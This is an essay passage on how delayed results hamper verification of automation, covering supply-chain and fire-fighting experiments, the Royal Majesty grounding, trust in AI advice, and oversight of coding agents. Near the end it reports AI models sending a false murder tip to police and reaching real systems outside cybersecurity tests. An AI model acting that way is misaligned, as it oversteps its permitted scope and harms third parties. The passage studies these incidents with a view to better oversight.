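Engineers have used predictive displays and supervisory control to deal with delay. Sheridan (1984) described a display that draws a computer model of the manipulator over the delayed video. The model responds to the operator's commands at once, and if the operator then holds still for one full delay, the video should catch up and match the model. With delays of one to three seconds, this made a variety of tasks much faster. *Space teleoperation through time delay* (Sheridan, 1993) reviewed supervisory control, in which the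 remote machine closes some of the feedback loops itself. For example, a robot arm can change how it responds to force as soon as it touches something, without waiting for an operator on Earth to see the contact. The operator sends goals and plans, so the operator's work becomes more anticipatory while the system as a whole uses more feedback.

### People who do not allow for the delay

In other experiments, people adapted to delay much less well. Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, used the Beer Distribution Game, in which players manage the stages of a supply chain from factory to shop. Each player orders stock to meet uncertain demand and tries to keep costs down. Orders take several simulated weeks to arrive.

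To anticipate well, a player has to count the goods already on order. Suppose a shop sells 1,000 units a week, delivery takes six weeks, and the stock is 1,000 units too low. The manager should order 2,000 units once and then go back to 1,000 a week. A manager who looks only at the current stock sees the same shortage for six weeks and orders 2,000 units each week, which adds up to 6,000 extra units instead of the 1,000 needed. Sterman compares this to a hungry customer in a restaurant who orders another dinner every time the waiter passes, until the first one arrives.

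Counting the goods on order does the same job as the Smith predictor's model, since both keep track of corrections that haven't shown up yet. Sterman described players' orders with a rule that has a separate weight for this:

order = expected sales + a × (desired stock − actual stock) + b × (desired supply line − actual supply line)

The supply line is everything ordered but not yet delivered. In the shop it should be 6 × 1,000 = 6,000 units. With a and b both equal to 1, the manager orders 2,000 units in the first week, which raises the supply line to 7,000. In the second week the last term is −1,000, and the order drops back to 1,000. If b is zero, the manager makes the hungry customer's mistake of ignoring what is already on order, and orders 2,000 units again.

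Sterman found that players largely failed to account for orders that had not yet arrived, and that their stocks swung widely. In the standard game, customer demand rises only once, from four cases of beer a week to eight, and then stays there. But most players blamed outside events for the swings that their own orders had caused. Sterman calls this an "open-loop mental model" because the players pictured a system in which their own actions had no effect on what happened to them later. Their ordering still relied on feedback, since they reacted to the latest stock figure rather than planning ahead, much as the juice operator reacted to the latest temperature.

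This is hard to reconcile with the claim that delay alone moves people toward anticipation. The players had a greater need to anticipate than Black's students, yet they anticipated less. The failure may not be permanent, though. In two experiments with the same game, Fu and Gonzalez found that people improved significantly with repeated practice, contrary to earlier findings.

The psychologist Berndt Brehmer studied delay with a simulated forest fire. The player acts as a fire chief who sees the fire on a map and sends out units, which take time to travel while the fire spreads. In earlier experiments, people quickly learned to respond fast and with many units when they could see the units travel and the fire spread. They had much more trouble with dead time and with late reports from the units. In *Achieving what cannot be done* (2004), Brehmer and Nählinder suggest that people had more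 trouble with these delays because they had to infer them, whereas they could watch a unit travel.

Brehmer and Nählinder tested whether people learn how much a fire will grow before the units reach it. Ten students each fought 28 simulated fires with eight units based in the middle of the map. Nearby fires needed one unit, while distant fires needed four by the time the units could arrive. The students sent an average of 3.2 units to the near fires and 4.2 to the distant ones, so they distinguished between the two but sent far too many units to the near fires. They lost an average of 5.7 squares of forest to the distant fires, although the right response from the base would have limited the loss to four.

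In the 40 seconds before each fire started, the students also moved nearly all of their units out from the base, so that some would be close wherever the fire broke out. This makes the unit counts harder to interpret, because the figures of one and four assume that the units start from the base. In a second experiment, 40 students could not move units before the fire started, and they sent about the same number of units to both kinds of fire. Brehmer and Nählinder conclude that people perform better when they can move units in advance.

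Spreading the units out in advance is a form of anticipation that doesn't require forecasting how far a fire will grow. It shortens the delay enough for an ordinary quick reaction to work. Supervisors might do something similar by checking more often on a controller they doubt, or by keeping a hand near the manual switch.

People therefore don't always do what a delay requires. If the process changes quickly, good control requires either a prediction or a shorter delay. Black's students and Ferrell's operators met this requirement, the beer game's players mostly didn't, and the fire chiefs found a way to avoid most of it.

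Several differences between the tasks could explain this. The manipulator's delay was constant, and everyone knew about it. Nothing moved except the arm, so each result clearly came from the last movement, and a premature correction led to a visible mistake within seconds. In the beer game, the results arrived weeks later in simulated time, mixed with the effects of other players' orders. The students who used the manipulator also had hours of practice. No experiment changed these conditions one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most.

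Supervising automation probably has more in common with the beer game. Faults start at unpredictable times, the process changes for reasons unrelated to the operator, and any of several earlier decisions may have caused a late result. Supervisors who have worked with one plant for years have a lot of useful practice, but much less with faults, which are rare.

Another gap remains between these experiments and Li's argument. As in Li's own examples, the delays were in the equipment or the simulated world, not in people's perception. Someone who knows that a picture is 3.5 seconds old can decide to wait 3.5 seconds, but an operator who looks at a display every few minutes, and whose opinion of the controller rests on the last 20 tasks, may not know how old that opinion is. An experiment could give one group a display that runs 10 seconds late and another group a current display that they can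 check only every 20 seconds, so that both groups' information is 10 seconds old on average. If only the first group learned to move and wait, the teleoperation results would be a poor guide to delays in people's own perception.

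## Why delayed results make automation harder to verify

Li's fourth premise is that anticipated decisions are harder to verify, because a late result is less likely to match what the operator expected. Verification is meant to find mismatches, so a mismatch is a problem only when the operator can't tell what caused it. A match can also mislead the operator if they would have seen the same thing with the automation broken. Long delays can cause both problems, but so can a poor display or a badly chosen check, and in those cases shortening the delay would help little.

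### Decisions with no result yet

Suppose the juice plant's controller chooses a heat setting every 5 minutes, and a laboratory reports 30 minutes later whether the juice from that setting was good. The controller makes six decisions, at minutes 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25, before the first result arrives. After that, a result arrives every 5 minutes, but at any given time the operator doesn't yet know how the last half hour of decisions turned out.

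An operator who needs 19 results to tell an 80% reliable controller from a 95% reliable one gets the nineteenth at minute 120, after 24 decisions. With instant results, the operator would have it at minute 90, after 19 decisions. The delay therefore adds half an hour and five decisions, and at 80% reliability about one of those five will be a failure. This is a small increase, and it stays the same however many results the operator needs.

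The delay matters more if the controller breaks down completely. An operator who gets results 30 minutes late finds out after six spoiled batches, compared with one if the results were instant.

These figures are based on the assumptions that the operator remembers what they expected from each setting, the laboratory's report identifies the setting, conditions stay the same, and nobody interferes. Li's premise becomes much more plausible when these assumptions fail.

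### Working out what a result means

By minute 30, the operator has to recall what they expected from the setting at minute 0, and they have formed five other expectations since. People don't remember their own predictions very well. In 1975 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth reported that people who had estimated the chances of various events later tended to remember giving higher estimates for the events they believed had happened. An operator with this tendency will feel that a surprising result was roughly what they expected, and will learn too little from it. They can avoid this by writing each prediction down.

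Results can also get mixed together. Suppose the juice from six settings runs into one tank, the laboratory tests only the tank, and one bad setting is enough to spoil it. A controller that is 95% reliable will then spoil about 26% of tanks, and one that is 80% reliable will spoil about 74%. By the same arithmetic as in Wald's test, the operator needs about 33 decisions instead of 19 to tell the two controllers apart. They also never learn which setting spoiled a tank, so they can't work out what kind of situation the controller handles badly.

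The controller may have changed by the time a result arrives. If it has a fault from minute 0 until someone repairs it at minute 18, the bad results arrive between minutes 30 and 45, and an operator who acts on them rejects a controller that now works. The plant may have changed too. If an unusually cold batch of juice arrived at minute 12, the setting the controller chose at minute 10 may have been reasonable at the time. To distinguish a bad decision from a change in the plant, the operator needs a record of the conditions as well as the prediction.

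A long wait also gives the operator more opportunities to step in. If there is a 10% chance that they will adjust the heat in any five-minute period, 90% of settings run untouched for five minutes, but only 53% for thirty. When the operator has made an adjustment and the juice turns out well, they don't know whether the controller's setting would have worked on its own. If they turn the controller off, they may get no further results from it. The untouched settings are also a biased sample, probably of the easier jobs.

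Finally, checking takes time that the operator could spend on other work. If comparing a laboratory report with the notes from half an hour earlier takes two minutes, checking every result takes up 40% of the operator's day, so they might reasonably check one in four. The nineteenth result they check then comes from the 76th decision and arrives after 6 hours and 45 minutes, rather than the two hours it would take if they checked every result. In this example, selective checking delays the nineteenth check far more than the laboratory does.

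### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

In June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket Island while carrying 1,509 people from Bermuda to Boston. It was about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the position error to a cable.

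The ship left Bermuda at noon on 9 June. By 13:11 the cable to its GPS antenna had come loose, and the receiver had lost the satellite signal. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and heading. These estimates did not allow for the wind and current, which were pushing the ship west-southwest. The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to check for that marker. The autopilot therefore kept the estimated position on the planned route while the ship moved steadily away from that route.

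The ship ran aground at 22:25 on 10 June. Lee and See say it drifted for 24 hours, and the NTSB says the crew failed to notice for more than 34 hours, but the times in the NTSB's account show that the ship grounded about 33 hours after the signal was lost.

The error grew to 17 miles over 33 hours, an average of about half a mile an hour. The ship also had Loran-C, a radio navigation system that did not use satellites. The navigator expected the Loran-C and GPS positions to differ by up to a mile near Bermuda, so a comparison in the first two hours would probably have looked normal. If the drift was steady, the gap would have been about two miles after four hours and nearly ten by eight the next morning. The crew could not have discovered the error immediately because it took time to grow, but this accounts for only two to four of the 33 hours.

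The crew checked the ship's position often during the remaining time, but their checks relied on the GPS receiver. Every hour the officer on watch marked the ship's position on a paper chart, using coordinates from the receiver. The captain looked at the chart and at a radar display that used the receiver's data to show the ship on a map of its route. The autopilot had an alarm that sounded if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own dead reckoning. Once the cable came loose, the receiver was also dead reckoning from the same compass and speed sensor, so the two positions agreed almost exactly however far the ship drifted.

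An hourly mark was about equally likely to fall on the planned route whether or not the receiver had a satellite signal, so in Wald's test it would have added almost nothing to the evidence. Thirty such marks would have added no more than one did. Making these checks more often or more quickly would not have helped.

The display made the lost signal harder to notice. When the receiver lost the signal, it gave a warning of chirps that lasted one second in total. It then displayed "DR" and "SOL" in small characters on a screen about three inches high, in the chart room behind the main console. The receiver could also trigger a louder external alarm, but nobody had connected one. The officers knew what the letters meant and read coordinates from the same screen, yet they all testified that they had not noticed the letters.

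Their past experience may help explain this. When the GPS signal had failed before, the map on the radar display usually jumped around and the autopilot's alarm went off, so the officers had learned to expect a GPS failure to be obvious. On this voyage they saw and heard no such signs. The NTSB suggests that after three and a half years of reliable service, they may also have thought it unnecessary to compare two independent sources.

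Someone may have looked at Loran-C. The chief officer testified that he compared the two systems at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found them about a mile apart. His testimony is hard to reconcile with the drift, because the ship must have been some 14 miles off course by then, and Loran-C showed the correct position after the grounding. The NTSB concluded that the crew were not deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

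The first independent result the crew were waiting for was a buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes, about 30 hours after the GPS signal was lost. The chief officer saw an object on the radar at about the expected time, in the expected direction and at the expected distance. He couldn't see it by eye because of the glare from the setting sun, but he took it for the right buoy. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 15 miles from the right one. Even after the long wait, the result seemed to confirm the prediction, but the match was false and apparently a coincidence. The chief officer later explained that he had felt no need to confirm the buoy because the GPS, which the buoy should have tested, showed the ship on course.

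In the last three hours, delay was no longer an obstacle because the evidence came quickly. The second officer did not see the next buoy, but told the captain that he had, because the GPS showed the ship on its route. Lookouts reported a yellow light, then high red lights, and later blue and white water directly ahead. The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket, which are not normally visible from the shipping lanes. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did not act on them. The crew had also left the depth alarm at 0 metres, its setting for harbours. At its usual setting of 3 metres, it could have warned them up to 40 minutes before the grounding.

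Because the crew had Loran-C, delay explains much less of the 33 hours than it would have if they had only had buoys to go by, when it would have explained about 30. Most of the remaining time is due to checks that could not have revealed the error and a warning that was easy to miss. The last three hours are due to officers trusting the display more than what they or the lookouts could see.

### Experiments on feedback about advice

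An accident can't show how the crew would have behaved with a shorter delay. To test the effect of delay, researchers would need to give people the same automated advice and vary only how long they wait to learn whether it was right. Few experiments seem to have done this. The closest recent ones either compare feedback with no feedback or study delayed feedback without a comparison group.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested the extreme case in which feedback never arrives. In their largest experiment, 420 students answered reasoning questions and then received advice from an AI on five of them, either in a conversation or as a one-line hint. On the first four, the AI always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong one with others. On the fifth, it always argued against a correct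 answer that the student felt confident about. Only half the groups learned the correct answer after each question.

| Students who had conversations | AI was right four times | AI was wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Learned the correct answers | 67% followed it on the fifth question | 21% followed it |
| Did not learn the correct answers | 38% followed it | 48% followed it |

With feedback, the AI's record made a large difference after only four results. Without feedback, it made no significant difference, and the figures went slightly in the opposite direction to what would be expected. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, students were unsure about the fifth question. Without feedback, 90% of those with a reliable adviser accepted its answer, as did 89% of those whose adviser had been wrong every time.

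Across the experiments, reliance tended to start high and fall only when people saw evidence of errors. If that holds more generally, people waiting for results rely on the opinion they started with, which seems to be favourable for AI advice. In the juice plant example, an operator would accept six decisions on that basis. But these experiments can't show how much a delay of an hour or a week would matter, since people might learn just as well from late results as from prompt ones.

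In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied how people respond to results that arrive late. Twenty-six people each played six naval battles with two AI advisers, one for defence and one for attack. Once a minute, the player decided how many of five aircraft to send to each task. The final score appeared after up to seven minutes.

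Scores depended mainly on when the player launched the defending aircraft. The best results came from launching them late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser recommended launching them early and in groups. After a bad score, many players noticed that something was wrong, but they kept the same defence and delayed their attacks, whose timing mattered less.

Parakh and Feigh attribute this to delayed feedback, but the experiment had no group with immediate feedback, so the players might have made the same mistake anyway. A running score was also visible throughout the game, so the feedback was only partly delayed. The result does illustrate the problem of mixed feedback, since one score reflected up to seven decisions and the advice of two systems. A more informative experiment would vary the delay and the mixing separately, giving some players a separate score for each decision seven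 minutes late and others a combined score at once.

### AI agents that work between reviews

Coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software on their own, combine several of these difficulties. They may make many decisions before anyone looks at the result. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed use of the company's coding agent, Claude Code. The median turn, from when the agent starts working to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. But the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

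By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, so the user can check it before it takes effect. As users gain experience, they more often let all actions run without approval, from about 20% of sessions among users with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%.

Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the figures don't establish it. Experienced users may interrupt more because they give the agent harder work, on which it makes more mistakes. The figures also don't show whether users were watching during the 91% of turns that nobody interrupted. By Claude's own classification, 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or a correction, and 17% happened because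 the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

People also supervised agents less on tasks that would be harder to review. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic points out that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

Asking for approval more often doesn't guarantee that anyone checks. *The human in the loop illusion*, from the newsletter Resilient Cyber, reports that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. A high rate is reasonable if nearly all the requests are harmless, and the figure doesn't show how many bad ones users approved. But the software developer Simon Willison argues that people get tired of clicking "OK" every few steps, and that such requests don't make agents safe. The hourly marks on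 the *Royal Majesty*'s chart had a similar weakness, because the crew made them without testing anything.

Thorough review has become a substantial burden. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites measurements from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual developers got more done with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per proposed code change grew several times faster than their output. The figures are consistent with people producing code faster than they can check it, but don't show that slow or hurried review caused the bugs.

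### Results without a comparison

People can also misjudge how much automation helps even when they get every result promptly. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to either allow or forbid AI tools.

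Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would reduce the time they needed by 24%. They took 19% longer with AI, but after the study they still believed that it had reduced their time by 20%.

The developers could judge time reasonably well in general, and their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, where 1 is a perfect match. But to judge how much time AI had saved on a task, a developer had to know how long it would have taken without AI, and each task was done only once. Suppose a task would have taken 100 minutes without AI and took 119 with it. A developer who thought AI had saved 20% would have to believe the task would otherwise have taken about 149 minutes. The trial could find the error because it compared many tasks done with AI to many done without it.

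The trial is therefore better evidence of the problem operators face when they step in than of the effect of delay. A developer who uses AI doesn't know what they would have done without it, just as an operator who steps in doesn't know what the controller would have done without help. A faster report on each task would not have corrected either belief.

The 19% figure also applies to the tools of early 2025 and is weak evidence about current ones. In a follow-up, METR (2026) collected data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks from August 2025 onward. The ten developers who had also been in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

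METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks in case those tasks were randomly assigned to the group without AI. Some developers also had trouble saying how long a task took, because they worked on other things while the agent ran. As people rely on automation more, it becomes harder to find out what would happen without it.

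The developers still seem to have had some idea of where AI helped most, even if they could not tell how much it helped. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the follow-up data and estimated a speed-up of 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall.

### Actions that nobody reviews for months

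Some errors last a long time because nobody looks for them. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip about a murder to a Philadelphia police website that collects information on unsolved cases. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the tip, a delay the police called unacceptable. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed that the company's models had taken unintended actions on real websites, and Fortune covered the tip the same month.

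The tip took effect as soon as the model sent it, so the delay came from human attention rather than a slow process, as when an operator rarely looks at a display. The two months include both the time until someone noticed and the time until Anthropic told the police, so detection took at most that long.

Another case from the same summer shows how quickly people can act once they look. On 23 July, Anthropic began to review transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found that models had reached real systems outside the tests. It stopped all such tests that day, but the earliest incidents dated from April and had gone undiscovered for about three months. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the review covered more than 141,000 cases, and that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

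### When waiting helps

In July, Anthropic could find incidents from April because it had kept the transcripts. This supports an obvious reply to Li that a delay can make verification easier. A late review can use a fuller record, and the reviewer has time to be careful.

An operator who checks a slow process too early can reach the wrong conclusion. Suppose the controller turns up the heat to warm the juice by 10 °C, and the plant responds with a time constant of 20 minutes. After 10 minutes the juice is only about 4 °C warmer, and an operator might conclude that the controller's decision was wrong. After an hour it is 9.5 °C warmer, and the decision looks right. The error on the *Royal Majesty* also became easier to detect with time. A comparison with Loran-C would have been ambiguous after two hours but would have clearly revealed the error after twenty.

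Extra time doesn't help much if people do nothing with it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports an experiment in which people answered questions with advice from an AI. When someone's trust was low, the system displayed a message for 10 seconds saying that the AI was thinking, then gave its advice. The pause did not make people's reliance more appropriate or their answers more accurate. Making people consider the advice closely when their trust was high improved both. The experiment doesn't directly compare the two measures, because they applied at different levels of trust, but it doesn't support the idea that a pause alone makes people more careful.

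A full record helps only if someone compares it with something independent. A machine on the *Royal Majesty*'s bridge printed the course and speed according to the GPS receiver. After the signal was lost, it printed alternating courses of 197° and 0° and a constant speed of 12.7 knots, while the ship was heading about 336°. The NTSB later used this printout, which had been available to the crew for 33 hours, to work out almost to the minute when the cable had come loose.

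Even a careful review with a complete record covers only decisions the automation has already made. How much that matters depends on whether people can undo those decisions. A developer can review code that an agent spent 45 minutes writing before anyone uses it, and may lose only time. Anthropic estimated in its field study that only 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The false tip to the police was one such action, and the police had it before anyone could review it.

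## Ways to shorten the delay or work with it

Whether a remedy is worthwhile depends on which delay is holding the operator up. Faster laboratory results help only if the operator looks at them, and a better display doesn't help an operator who is still waiting for the results.

### Displays that look ahead

One way to help people notice a slow change is to show where the reading is heading. Many airliners have an arrow beside the airspeed that points to the speed the aircraft will reach in about ten seconds if it keeps accelerating at the present rate. A trend display of this kind calculates

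predicted reading = current reading + rate of change × time ahead.

Suppose the juice plant's steam supply weakens, and the juice cools from 72 °C toward 62 °C with a time constant of 10 minutes. An ordinary alarm set at 68 °C goes off just after minute 5. At minute 1 the reading is about 71 °C, which looks harmless. But it has dropped by nearly a degree in a minute, so a trend display that projects the temperature four minutes ahead shows about 67 °C, and the operator gets the warning four minutes earlier.

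The drawback is false warnings. If each reading has a typical random error of 0.3 °C, a four-minute prediction based on the last two readings has a typical error of 1.9 °C, because it multiplies the difference between them by four. A plant working normally at 72 °C would then appear to be heading below 68 °C about once in 50 readings, or about once an hour at one reading a minute. Averaging over more readings reduces the false warnings but makes the display slower to respond.

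A trend display also doesn't show the effect of corrections that are still on their way. If the operator turns up the heat and the temperature takes three minutes to respond, the trend stays flat in the meantime, and the operator may turn up the heat again. A predictor display avoids this by using a model of the plant to predict the temperature. It starts from the latest reading and the control settings of the last three minutes, calculates the temperature a few seconds ahead, uses that result to calculate the next one, and draws the whole curve. It repeats the calculation with every new reading. The operator sees the curve reach the right temperature at minute 3 and can leave the heat alone. The best evidence for such displays is still Sheridan's work with remote manipulators.

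If the model is wrong, the predicted curve is wrong too. Suppose scale has built up on the heater, so a setting that should warm the juice by 3 °C warms it by only 2 °C. The display shows the juice reaching its target, and no reading contradicts this until minute 3, when the temperature is 1 °C short. If the display then redraws the curve from the new reading, the operator may not realise that the last prediction was wrong. Leaving the old curve on the screen beside the actual readings would make the error visible.

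A predictor display is more dangerous when it gets no new readings. After the *Royal Majesty* lost its satellite signal, its map was in effect a predictor display with no new readings to correct it. A display can show that readings have stopped by widening the predicted line as the last good reading gets older.

An alert has to come early enough for the operator to respond and for the process to react. In the cooling example, the trend display gives about four minutes' warning. If a change in heat takes three minutes to reach the juice, the operator has one minute to notice the alert, find the cause and act. That may be enough for the average operator, but takeover times suggest that some people take much longer.

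Predicting eight minutes ahead would give operators more time, but the typical error would rise to 3.6 °C. The healthy plant would then produce about eight false warnings an hour. Operators would probably start to ignore the warnings, and the delay would return.

### Learning from fewer results

With a log of past results, an operator doesn't have to wait for new ones to judge a system's reliability, but a single overall percentage can hide a recent change. Suppose a controller got 95% of its first 1,000 tasks right, and a software update then lowered its reliability to 80%. After 40 more tasks, its overall success rate would still be about 94%, while the rate for the last 40 would be about 80%. The log should give both figures, because a rate based on fewer tasks varies more by chance.

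Confidence information also helps, by showing operators which tasks need checking. Suppose a controller is 90% reliable overall. It reports 99% confidence on 80% of tasks and gets 99% of those right, and it reports 54% confidence on the other 20% and gets 54% of those right. An operator who checks only the low-confidence tasks checks a fifth of the total but finds about nine in ten failures. This works only if the confidence figures are accurate, and people may need practice to interpret them.

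More information about how automation works generally seems to help, though it takes time to read. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues report in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that people used automation more accurately when it was more transparent in this way. Letting operators choose how much to see was no better than a fixed setting.

Training can show people failures that they would otherwise wait months to see. In 2008 the psychologists Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey reported an experiment in which 24 people managed a simulated process with an automated aid for diagnosing faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly than those who had only heard that it could fail, though even they didn't check everything they should have. Trainers can only stage failures they have thought of, and operators who see many failures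 in one day may come to expect them too often.

Some operations happen too fast for an operator to read an explanation during them. Christopher Miller, a human factors researcher, has proposed explaining before and after the operation instead, much as a manager briefs staff in advance and reviews the results with them afterwards.

In the juice plant, the operator could run a simulation before the shift to see how the controller would handle an unusually cold batch and when it would stop. During the shift, the display would only need to show whether the controller was following the plan. Afterwards, the operator could replay the controller's decisions with the reasons for each and change the plan if necessary.

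Miller's proposal gives the operator a better internal model and lets them do the reading when they can do it properly. It doesn't reveal a failure any sooner, and it helps least in situations that the plan didn't foresee. The proposal is an argument about design, so experiments still need to test how much it would improve people's beliefs.

### Systems that estimate trust

Automation could also estimate how much a person trusts it and adjust what it shows them. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) tested this in an online game. In each mission, players searched 15 buildings, half of which contained gunmen. A search took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 seconds in heavy armour, but a player who met gunmen in light armour lost another 20 seconds. A robot inspected each building first and recommended which armour to wear, and it was right 70% of the time.

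The robot's reports had three levels of transparency. The lowest level showed players only the robot's finding and recommendation. The middle level added a bar showing how much danger the sensor had detected, and the highest added seven thermal images that players could judge for themselves.

The system can't observe trust directly, so it models trust as either high or low. After each decision, it updates the probability of high trust based on whether the player followed the advice. It estimates workload similarly, from how long the player took to decide. In the version that Akash and colleagues fitted to data from 196 players, a player with high trust follows the advice 98% of the time, and a player with low trust rejects it 99.7% of the time. If the probability of high trust is 87% and the player rejects the advice, Bayes' rule lowers that probability to about 13%.

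With percentages this extreme, trust as the model defines it is almost the same as following advice. The model therefore can't be used to detect a delay between trust and reliance. It can also misclassify caution as trust, because a cautious player will accept a recommendation to wear heavy armour whatever they think of the robot.

The system then chooses the transparency level that minimises the expected weighted sum of the time lost through the player's choice of armour and the time spent deciding. When the designers give good decisions much more weight than speed, the system tends to show the thermal images to players who probably trust the robot a great deal. When the two are weighted equally, it never shows the images, because studying them takes too long.

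Akash and colleagues tested three versions of the system in two further experiments, with 197 players after exclusions. Always showing the images led to the best decisions and the slowest responses. The adaptive versions fell between the lowest and highest fixed levels on both measures, so designers can use them to choose a compromise. But the experiments don't show that responding to each player's trust helped, because no comparison group saw the images just as often but at random.

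Azevedo-Sa (2020) tested an automated car that changed its style of communication to encourage drivers who trusted it too little and warn those who trusted it too much. Trust moved in the intended direction in both cases, and the average period of miscalibrated trust became about 40% shorter.

A car like this needs an estimate of the driver's trust to act on. The same research group developed a Kalman filter to produce one, using data from 80 people in a driving simulator. The simulated car asked drivers to take over when an obstacle blocked the road, but for most drivers it also gave false alarms, missed obstacles, or both. Drivers earned points in a visual search task while the car drove itself.

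The filter first predicts how each correct alarm, false alarm or miss will change trust. It then corrects the prediction using the share of time the driver spent looking at the search task, the share of time the automation was on, and how fast the driver scored points. It treats higher values of these three measures as signs of more trust.

The researchers fitted the model to 76 drivers and tested it on the other four. Its typical error was less than 10 points on a 100-point scale for one driver and less than 20 for the other three. For one driver, the estimate lagged so far behind reported trust that it did not catch up during a drive with 12 obstacles or false alarms. After one false alarm, the same driver reported less trust but then paid more attention to the search task, and the estimate rose. Drivers could earn a cash bonus for a high search score, so money as well as trust may have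 influenced their behaviour.

The filter also needs a signal when the car has made a mistake. A car may recognise a false alarm as it approaches the supposed obstacle, but if it never detects a real obstacle, the filter gets no signal to lower its estimate of the driver's trust. An estimator could at least show how uncertain its estimate is. The set-based method in *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* (2026) gives a range of possible values instead of one best guess. Williams and colleagues suggest matching each supervisor to a group of people with similar trust patterns, so that the system could use the group's model and collect fewer trust ratings.

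### Calibrating trust or raising it

Some researchers mainly study how to increase trust. In *Situational Awareness, Drivers Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (2019), drivers who received information about the driving situation trusted an automated car more than drivers who did not. Boyko's student thesis, *An Approach to Adapting Automated Vehicle Behaviour to Real-Time User Trust* (2024), used a simulator study with 45 people to test whether a personalised speed could raise trust among those who began with little.

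More trust is an improvement only for people who had too little. A good test would therefore check that the display raises trust in reliable automation and lowers it in unreliable automation.

In the armour game, raising trust could make players slower. If the robot recommends light armour and the player has no other information, following the advice takes 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds on average. Ignoring it and wearing heavy armour takes 7 seconds. The thermal images help because they let players see when the advice is wrong. In three of the four situations Akash and colleagues modelled, the images were also the most likely of the three levels to turn high trust into low trust.

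Their system and Azevedo-Sa's can lower trust as well as raise it, so both are real attempts at calibration. It is less clear whether the effects last. Qu, Zhou and colleagues found in *Understanding trust calibration in automated driving* that drivers' trust rose during short simulator sessions but had dropped four months later. A display that seems to calibrate trust in an hour-long experiment may need testing again months later.

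### When to give advice

Advice can steer people's judgement if they see it before deciding. If they decide first, they can use the advice to test their judgement, and they also have a record of what they thought at the time, unaltered by hindsight.

*Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in a study of 50 licensed US pharmacists. The pharmacists looked at photographs and decided whether the pills in a bottle matched the prescription. Each did 100 checks with an AI's assessment visible from the start, 100 in which the assessment appeared only if the AI disagreed with their decision, and 100 with no AI. In the two AI conditions, they learned immediately whether they and the AI had been right, and they rated their trust from 0 to 100 after each check. The researchers added images that the AI got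 wrong, which reduced its accuracy from 98.5% to about 79%.

Trust changed by an average of 5.9 points per check when the advice was visible from the start and 5.4 when it could come only afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance. In the second condition, trust changed by 15.4 points when the AI interrupted and 2.6 when it did not.

Most of the difference probably comes from the AI's mistakes, so this is weaker evidence that interruptions unsettle trust than it seems. The pharmacists were usually right, so an AI that appeared only when it disagreed with them was usually wrong when it appeared. In the published counts, 81% of the interruptions were AI errors, compared with about 1% of the checks without an interruption.

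A fairer comparison uses only checks on which the AI made the same kind of error. When it wrongly rejected the correct pills, trust fell by 18.1 points if it interrupted the pharmacist and by 16.0 if the error had been visible from the start, so timing made a difference of about two points. When the pharmacist had made the same mistake, so that the AI did not interrupt, trust fell by only 10.8 points, though this happened in fewer than 30 checks.

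If the AI had its normal accuracy and the pharmacists still made mistakes as often as they did in the experiment, roughly three-quarters of the interruptions would be correct, instead of a fifth. Kim and colleagues suggest interrupting only when the AI is confident, which would help as long as it isn't also confident when it is wrong.

The published results cover trust but don't show which timing led to fewer dispensing errors. Kim and colleagues describe two earlier studies with conflicting results on accuracy. Physicians made better diagnoses when the advice came after their own judgement, but veterinary radiologists did better when they saw the advice first and rarely changed their minds when it came later.

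### Making the wait safe

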